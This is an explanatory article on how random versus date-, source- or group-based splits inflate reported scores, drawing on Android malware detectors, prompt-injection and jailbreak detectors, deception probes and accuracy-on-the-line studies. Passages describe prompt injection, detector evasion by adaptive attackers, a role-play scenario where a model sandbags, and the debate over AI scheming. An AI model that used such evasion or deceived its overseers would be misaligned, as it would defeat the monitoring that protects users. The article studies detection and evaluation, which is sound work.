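Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, studied this problem in Android apps, where published detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. They collected 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, within the range of estimates for Android apps in general. They retested two detectors on these apps. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses many yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

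Ten-fold cross-validation with a random split gave an F1 of 0.91 for DREBIN and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of nearly every family in the training set, including some newer than the test apps. A deployed detector has no examples of families that don't exist yet. The split by date combines two of the errors defined earlier, because later apps include new families and also come from a changed population.

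The drop may not be due to time alone, because the detectors also had less training data in the split by date. They trained on a single year of apps, compared with nine-tenths of three years of apps in cross-validation.

### How the proportion of malware changes the score

F1 depends on how common malware is in the test set. With TP for malware detected, FP for benign apps wrongly flagged and FN for malware missed,

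F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a detector finds 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it makes 80 correct detections, 45 false alarms and 20 misses, so its F1 is 0.71. Among 1,000 apps with 900 malicious ones, the figures are 720, 5 and 180, and its F1 is 0.89. The same detector gets a higher F1 on the second set because there are fewer benign apps to flag wrongly.

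The MaMaDroid paper reported its best F1, 0.99, on data with 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues repeated their tests with 90% malware in both the training and test sets.

| Split | DREBIN, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| By date | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

When 90% of the apps in a test set are malware, a rule that calls every app malicious has an F1 of 0.95. Scores of 0.94 and 0.96 on such a test set are therefore no evidence of skill, even though the split by date seems to do almost no harm.

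Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app, the benign and malicious apps in each period must have the same range of dates, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Without the second rule, the malicious apps could be older than the benign ones, and a detector could then recognise benign apps by their use of functions that Android added later.

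### Later tests by date

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps, training detectors on those from 2014 and testing on those from 2015 to 2018. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 under a random split to 0.47 under the split by date, and a neural network with the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Changes over time had less effect on detectors of Windows malware and malicious PDF files.

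More recent data show a similar contrast. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of an established malware detector fell only slightly, from 0.948 on the earliest quarter of the test samples to 0.905 on the latest quarter, which was about 18 months newer. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports a much larger drop for Android apps dating from 2017 to 2025. The task was to assign each app to one of 26 classes, either benign or a type of malware. Average accuracy across five methods was 74.9% with a random split and 56.4% with a split by date.

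The share of benign apps also changed over those years, which makes the drop hard to interpret. In a second experiment, the same methods were 88.8% accurate when trained and tested on apps up to April 2022, and 62.8% accurate when trained and tested on later ones. *Better Call Graphs* interprets this as a sign that recent apps are harder to classify, but notes that the class mix may contribute. Always answering "benign" would have been right for 84.9% of the first test set and 32.7% of the second, so the methods beat this baseline by about 4 percentage points in the first case and about 30 in the second.

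Network-attack detectors can be used to test whether time affects detection error mainly by bringing new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares a random split with one that trains on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tests on the rest. A random forest detected 100% of attacks under the random split and 99.5% under the split by date, since both left every type of attack in the training data. When the test attacks were of a type absent from training, the forest detected 76% on average, and two other detectors found 40% and 26%. However, the later traffic came from the same recordings as the earlier traffic, so the split by date covered little real change.

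Even when a detector is trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, its score can depend on which years are chosen. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five Android malware detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, using four pairs of consecutive years. On one dataset, the average monthly F1 of one detector, MalScan, was 0.42 when it was trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when it was trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such pairs.

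The dates can also be wrong. Attackers can easily change the creation date stored in an app, and old malware sometimes returns to circulation years later. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date a market published the app.

Testing a detector on several years of data without retraining it shows how fast it goes out of date, but many detectors receive updates. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), detection scores fell as malware changed and tended to recover when retraining was effective. A company that retrains every month should therefore train on all data up to the end of one month, test on the next month, and repeat over many months.

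### Apps from different markets

Chow and colleagues set out to explain why all five detectors scored consistently higher on one of two popular datasets, even though both cover the same years and follow all three of the rules above. In the dataset with the higher scores, nearly all the benign apps came from Google's app market, while 82% of the malware came from a separate malware collection.

One experiment used benign and malicious apps from Google's market and a group of other sources to test whether an app's source affects measured performance. When all the apps came from Google's market, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.776. When the benign apps came from one group of sources and the malware from the other, its F1 rose to 0.899. Swapping the sources in the test set only then reduced the F1 to 0.082. DREBIN had mostly learned where apps came from, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise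 hospitals. A split by date would not reveal this, because the link between source and label can last for years.

### Prompts to language models

Detectors of malicious prompts have the same problem with sources. Many companies let language models act on the emails, documents and web pages they read. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in such text to redirect the model. Other malicious prompts ask for harmful content directly, or use role-play and similar framing to get around a model's safety training. Developers place a detector in front of the model to block both kinds.

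Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested malicious-prompt detectors at the security company Zenity on about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. One dataset consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron, and another of attempts to make a model reveal a password.

The detectors were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as features. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations. For the main model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The probe takes the list h from the final layer at the end of the user's message and computes

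probability that the prompt is malicious = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged.

Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, a grouped split that holds out each dataset in turn, and calculated the AUC over the pooled held-out scores. Two of the datasets were so alike that Fomin merged them, leaving 17. The table shows the AUC for probes on four language models, with the gaps in percentage points as the paper reports them. The last gap does not match its two AUCs, which differ by 16.9 points.

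| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Pooling the scores may account for part of this rise. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the best threshold varied widely across datasets, so a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

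Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allowed a comparison of accuracy for each one.

| Dataset | Official test set | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so a small gap between them could be due to chance. The Deepset test set has only 116 prompts, which gives its accuracy a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

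Accuracy on a left-out dataset was hard to predict from the dataset's type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe detected 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The Llama probe also detected 98.9% of the injections in a dataset where they were hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

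### What recognising the dataset is worth

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising which of these 11 datasets a prompt came from is enough to label it. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right for 89.1% of prompts when it used the final layer's activations and 96.6% when it used features derived from an earlier layer.

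Under a random split, a detector could score well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Given the sizes of the datasets, a rule that identified the dataset perfectly but used no other information about the prompt would be right for 90% of the prompts if it always gave the dataset's more common label. If it ranked prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset, its AUC would be 0.97. A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is therefore only slightly better than a detector could achieve without recognising any attacks.

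With 4,096 features and only 17 datasets, a linear probe can learn such a rule if prompts from the same dataset lie close together, as with the linear classifiers on REVE's EEG features.

### Evidence that complicates the explanation

The probes relied on more than recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Half the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help to label them. The probe was 94.5% accurate on the dataset's official test set, but its accuracy fell by 25.4 points when Fomin left the dataset out of training. Across five datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, the average gap was 12.5 points.

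Including a sixth mixed dataset, BIPIA, raises this average to 41.1 points according to the paper, but that figure seems wrong. The Llama probe averages 74% accuracy across the six datasets when each is left out, so the gap could not exceed 26 points even if cross-validation accuracy were 100%.

The gap on mixed datasets could have several causes. The malicious half of a dataset may have its own style or format, which helps a detector only within that dataset. The datasets may also define "malicious" differently. Some datasets contain attacks that are rare in the others, and a detector will do worse on those even if it uses no shortcut. Leaving a dataset out can therefore measure new-population error as well as new-group error.

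To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is left out:

retention of feature j = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

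A retention near 1 means the feature's weight does not depend on any one dataset. If a weight falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, the retention is 0.05, and the feature was useful mainly because of that dataset. Fomin counted 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. The count ranges from 7 to 28 for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

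Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin concludes that other features compensated for the removal, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. If hundreds of features reflect a prompt's source, a classifier could still use the ones that remain. But the result would look the same if the 14 features had never mattered, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

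In a second experiment, Fomin removed information about the dataset more thoroughly by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, then training the probe. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that help to recognise attacks, so removing information about the dataset also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

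This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. Others included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and training a network so that its internal features don't show which dataset an example came from. The remedies changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The tuning was not exhaustive, so other settings might do better.

Even the results for left-out datasets may be slightly too good. About 10% of the prompts, all benign, were exact copies of prompts in other datasets, so when Fomin left out one dataset, copies of some of its prompts remained in the training data. Fomin also chose which layer of each language model to use by its accuracy on left-out datasets, which favours high scores.

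However, a company's own traffic may resemble the training data more closely than a left-out dataset does. Fomin warns that the test can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which datasets it includes. The test also measures only a fixed shift between existing datasets. An attacker who adapts can keep trying until a prompt gets through, and no split of old prompts estimates the error against that attacker.

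### Two other tests of prompt detectors

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared random and grouped splits of 43,523 prompts from nine sources. They trained several classifiers that use word and character frequencies and take less compute to run than a language model. With a random split, the best one's F1 was within a point of a fine-tuned language model's. When they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, all of these classifiers had an F1 below 0.43.

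Attacks made up 55% of the test set under the random split and 97% under the split by source. A higher share of attacks normally raises F1, which makes the drop more striking. Labeling every prompt malicious would have given an F1 of 0.98 under the split by source. With so few benign prompts there, a classifier with an F1 of 0.43 found only about 27% of the attacks.

The classifiers rated 72% of the attacks from new sources as benign with high confidence, probably because words absent from the training sources had almost no weight. Some systems first use a classifier that needs little compute and send only uncertain cases to one that needs more. When Majhi and colleagues tested this arrangement on the new sources, it raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573, because the first classifier was seldom uncertain.

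Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same overconfidence in three detectors already released by companies. Without retraining them, Biswas set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other datasets and kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors rated the missed attacks, on average, at least 99% likely to be harmless.

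Calibration error, a common check on such probabilities, did not reveal this. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the prompts to which it assigns a 10% probability really are attacks. For one detector, the average calibration error was 0.062 over all prompts in a test, which looks good, but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 benign prompts. Because attacks made up only 7% of the prompts, even an error of 0.907 on them added only about 0.065 to the overall average.

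Fomin and Majhi et al. retrained their classifiers without the test sources, so they know what was in the training data. Biswas tested finished products, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but the results cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar data from weaknesses the detectors would have on any data. Buyers can combine the two approaches by testing a finished detector on recent, labelled prompts from their own systems and counting misses separately for each kind of attack.

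### Probes for deception

Researchers also use linear probes to detect when a language model is being deceptive, and these probes transfer unevenly to new settings. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B could lie. Its AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm that it had not used insider information, 0.706 when it had to report on its trading, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly on a task. Probes trained in these three new settings reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations contained usable information about deception in every setting. These results come from one language model and one training dataset, but Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar pattern with another model. Their standard probe had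 an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets and 0.374 on the worst of them, where it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Because each of these probes was trained and tested on the same dataset, its score may depend partly on features peculiar to that dataset.

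## Whether a random-split score still ranks models correctly

A random split can understate the error of every model and still rank the models correctly, in which case a developer who only has to choose between models could keep using it. On the entrance-exam data, it would have led the developer to choose the wrong model, because the linear model beat the random forest under the random split but lost to it on unseen education boards. That example covers only two models and three boards. Studies with hundreds or thousands of models have found that the order was preserved in some settings and scrambled or even reversed in others.

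The main evidence that models keep their order when the data distribution changes comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to large neural networks, mostly to recognise what a picture shows. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same distribution as its training data (familiar data) and on images from a different distribution (shifted data).

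For most of the shifts, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after the team applied a probit transform to both. The transform replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The R² below is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy between models that the line accounts for.

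| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten classes | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 classes | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
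| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line." Changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of familiar training data usually moved the model along the line.

### A large drop that leaves the order unchanged

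Suppose the line is z′ = 0.7z − 0.5, where z is the transformed familiar accuracy and z′ the transformed shifted accuracy.

| Model | Familiar accuracy | z | z′ | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2.33 | 1.13 | 87% |
| B | 95% | 1.64 | 0.65 | 74% |
| C | 80% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 54% |

Model A's error rises from 1% on familiar data to 13% on shifted data, so its familiar score is far too low as an estimate of its shifted error. But the familiar scores still rank the three models correctly, as they would whenever the models' familiar and shifted errors fall on an upward-sloping line.

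Small differences near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to. A model with a familiar accuracy of 98% would score 83% on the shifted data, about 4 points below A. But with 500 familiar test images, that 98% has a standard error of 0.6 points, so chance could easily put the model ahead of A. Ranking is even harder when many models have similar scores, like the eight networks on the children's chest X-rays, whose balanced accuracies were all within 0.060 of one another.

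### Why many features can produce a line

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and d features. The features of class y centre on yμ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a transformed accuracy of

z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the shifted data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

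z′ = (α/γ)z + (β/γσ) cos φ

where φ is the angle between θ and Δ. The first term is the same line for every classifier, and the second moves each classifier off it. A random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to any fixed one, with a cosine of about 1/√d. That is 0.1 for 100 features and 0.003 for 100,000, so with many features the second term nearly vanishes.

This works only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. Shortcuts break that condition. If pneumonia networks give weight to a hospital's metal markers, and those markers are not associated with pneumonia at the next hospital, the shift directly opposes those weights. The networks that relied most on the markers lose the most accuracy.

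### Equal scores, different models

Miller and colleagues' clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The line relating the two accuracies had an R² of only 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs barely changed it, to 0.39.

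The usual explanation for models that perform alike on familiar data but differ this much elsewhere is underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one a model learns. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) credits this explanation to D'Amour and colleagues, among others. In the COVID-19 datasets whose positive X-rays all came from one source, a network that detected disease and a network that detected the source could both score nearly 100% under a random split, and a larger test set would not help tell them apart. Even the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, can affect which rule it learns. Teney and colleagues cite a study in which copies of BERT trained with different seeds had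 similar accuracy on familiar sentence pairs from MNLI but varied widely on another test of the same task.

Some of the scatter on Camelyon17 may be noise. The new hospital's images come from only ten slides, and images from one slide resemble each other, so the effective sample is far smaller than the number of images. Miller and colleagues simulated this with photos of planes and cats, filling the test sets with altered copies of a few originals. The R² of the line was 0.66 with very few originals and rose to 0.94 with hundreds.

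Using knowledge of the shift also helped. When the team randomly altered the colours of the training images to mimic staining differences between hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital increased and the R² rose to 0.77.

Another exception seems to fit the simple model, which requires the noise to grow by the same proportion in every direction. Adding independent noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 photos gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same pixel correlations as the photos gave 0.93.

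### When the better score belongs to the worse model

A random split can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the real signs of a disease lead to the right answer in 80% of cases on any data, while a shortcut is right in 90% of familiar cases and 30% of shifted ones. If a classifier uses the shortcut in a share w of cases and the real signs in the rest, its accuracy is 80 + 10w percent on familiar data and 80 − 50w percent on shifted data. A classifier that relies more on the shortcut therefore loses five points after the shift for each point it gains under the random split.

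Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using one to ten passes over the data and ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher familiar accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. The familiar accuracies covered a narrow range, so the team trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These showed the trade-off more clearly, with accuracy at the new hospital rising with familiar accuracy up to a point and then falling.

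The same data show how a study could miss this. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together but kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling pattern disappeared, leaving a nearly vertical strip of models with equal familiar accuracy. A developer who discards every model without a top familiar score will see only that strip.

Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, of varying strength, in four of five further datasets, including the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. So reversals do happen with real data, but the researchers say it is difficult to estimate how often. The penalty also produced classifiers that few developers would train without it.

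Shortcuts may not be the only cause of a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data.

### Reversals hidden inside an average

Even where the line holds for a whole shifted test set, it may fail for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts:

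1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size, S.
4. Give every shifted example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to S.

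For each test set, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

| Shifted test set | Subset (share of test set) | Correlation: all, subset | Rank correlation: all, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85, −0.46 | 0.84, −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98, −0.96 | 0.90, −0.73 |
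| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80, −0.62 | 0.48, 0.28 |
| Photos from another collection | 800 (30%) | 0.95, −0.33 | 0.61, −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99, −0.54 | 0.81, −0.28 |
| Wildlife at another camera | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89, −0.40 | 0.60, −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 (6%) | 0.81, −0.30 | 0.67, 0.35 |

(For the X-ray subset, the paper gives a correlation of −0.60 in one place and −0.46 in another.)

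A search through 71,433 X-rays could find a reversal by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples and another 20% to tune the search, then calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. If the reversal had come only from accidental errors in the first 60%, it should have vanished in the final 20%. For the X-rays, it weakened but remained even when the final models had entirely different architectures from the first group. In random subsets, the correlation was positive, as it was in the full test set.

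These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they test new models on the same examples, so they do not show that the reversal would occur with new patients. Testing that would require a description of the subset that researchers could apply to new X-rays. The available description is weak, because a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of all of them.

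Wrong labels could also cause a reversal that persists in new models, because better models disagree with wrong labels more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the most frequently misclassified examples usually gave correlations near zero. For the X-rays, however, the 7,500 most frequently misclassified examples gave a correlation of −0.44.

A subset that reverses a ranking can be much larger than the group of examples that causes the reversal. Suppose a strong model and a weak one both classify the same 700 of 1,000 images correctly. Of another 200, the strong model gets 80% right and the weak one 60%. Of the last 100, the strong model gets 40% right and the weak one 60%. The strong model scores higher overall, by 900 to 880, but lower on a subset made of the 700 and the 100, by 740 to 760. This subset holds 80% of all the images, although the strong model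 does worse on only 10% of all the images.

Rank correlations matter most for choosing a model. In two of the seven subsets they stayed positive, so the reversal there depends on the size of the differences between models, not their order. On the full test sets, the rank correlations were lower than the ordinary correlations, sometimes much lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.48 means that familiar accuracy orders only about two-thirds of model pairs correctly. A few very poor models can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the good models, the only ones a developer would consider, are in almost random order.

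### Rankings on tables of data

Changing the split on the same dataset tests more directly whether the models keep the same ranking. *Beyond IID* (2026) benchmarks 11 kinds of model on 142 tables of data, such as transactions or patient records. For each table, the team chose a random split, a grouped split or a split by date to match its intended use.

For two of the grouped datasets, the team also ranked the models under a random split. It measured the agreement between the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so the random split reversed about a quarter of the pairs on one dataset and a fifth on the other. The team presents these two datasets as examples, and they may not be typical.

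Other choices can change a ranking just as much. When records in a group have different labels, the benchmark removes the column that names the group. Ranking the models on the unaltered data gave a τ of 0.43 with the benchmark's own ranking.

*Beyond IID* cites earlier work showing that, when records are dated, a random split favours models that can exploit information from later records. In its own results, tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and need no further training on a new one, did best on the tables split randomly but trailed older methods on those split by group or date.

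Most of the deficit on dated tables seems to come from their size, since 57% of them had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. After the team accounted for size and other properties, the split by date no longer made a significant difference, but the grouped split did. A developer who compared models only on tables with random splits might therefore choose the wrong kind of model for new hospitals or customers. However, the tables differ between the three kinds of task, so the split may not fully explain the difference.

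Random splits did less harm when the team used them only to tune each model's settings. The models kept the same order on properly split test data (τ = 1.00), although tuning with grouped or dated splits gave better results on average.

### A dispute over what the line shows

Accuracy on the line has also come up in a debate about whether future AI systems might behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals, which some researchers call scheming. One argument for expecting this is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a well-behaved system needs fairly specific ones, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, because far more functions do that than generalise.

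Belrose and Pope give evidence that networks generalise, mentioning one that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples and could solve new problems. They also cite Miller and colleagues as showing that training performance predicts test performance very well, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data.

In the comments, a reader pointed out that Miller and colleagues had compared accuracy on shifted data with accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, not on the training data itself. The distinction matters because a network that has memorised its training data scores perfectly on it, however well or badly it does on other data. According to another comment, held-out accuracy is the relevant comparison anyway and random splits are easy to make, but it might be harder to test a system in situations where it could really take over.

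Another reply disputed that random splits are easy. Suppose a language model trains on news articles, and ten nearly identical articles report each important event. A random split then tests the model mostly on events that were in its training data, so it could pass even if it were very bad at predicting new events. The duplicates are hard to filter out because they are worded differently.

The reply describes the difference between seen-group and new-group error, with events as the groups. It does not undermine the addition example, where the test problems were new. The reply alone also does not show that duplicates would change how models rank, since they could raise every model's score and keep the order the same.

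But Miller and colleagues' wildlife photos suggest that duplicates can spoil the ranking too. The cameras take pictures in bursts, and the first version of the dataset randomly split pictures from the training cameras between the training set and the familiar test set, so near-copies ended up in both. Scores on the familiar test set then predicted performance at new cameras much less well than when the dataset was split by date. Nearly all the pretrained models scored high on the familiar test set, but their performance at new cameras varied widely. The two experiments also differed in some training settings, although Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. A comparable remedy for news articles would be to keep all reports of an event on the same side of the split, or to test models only on events that happened after the last training article.
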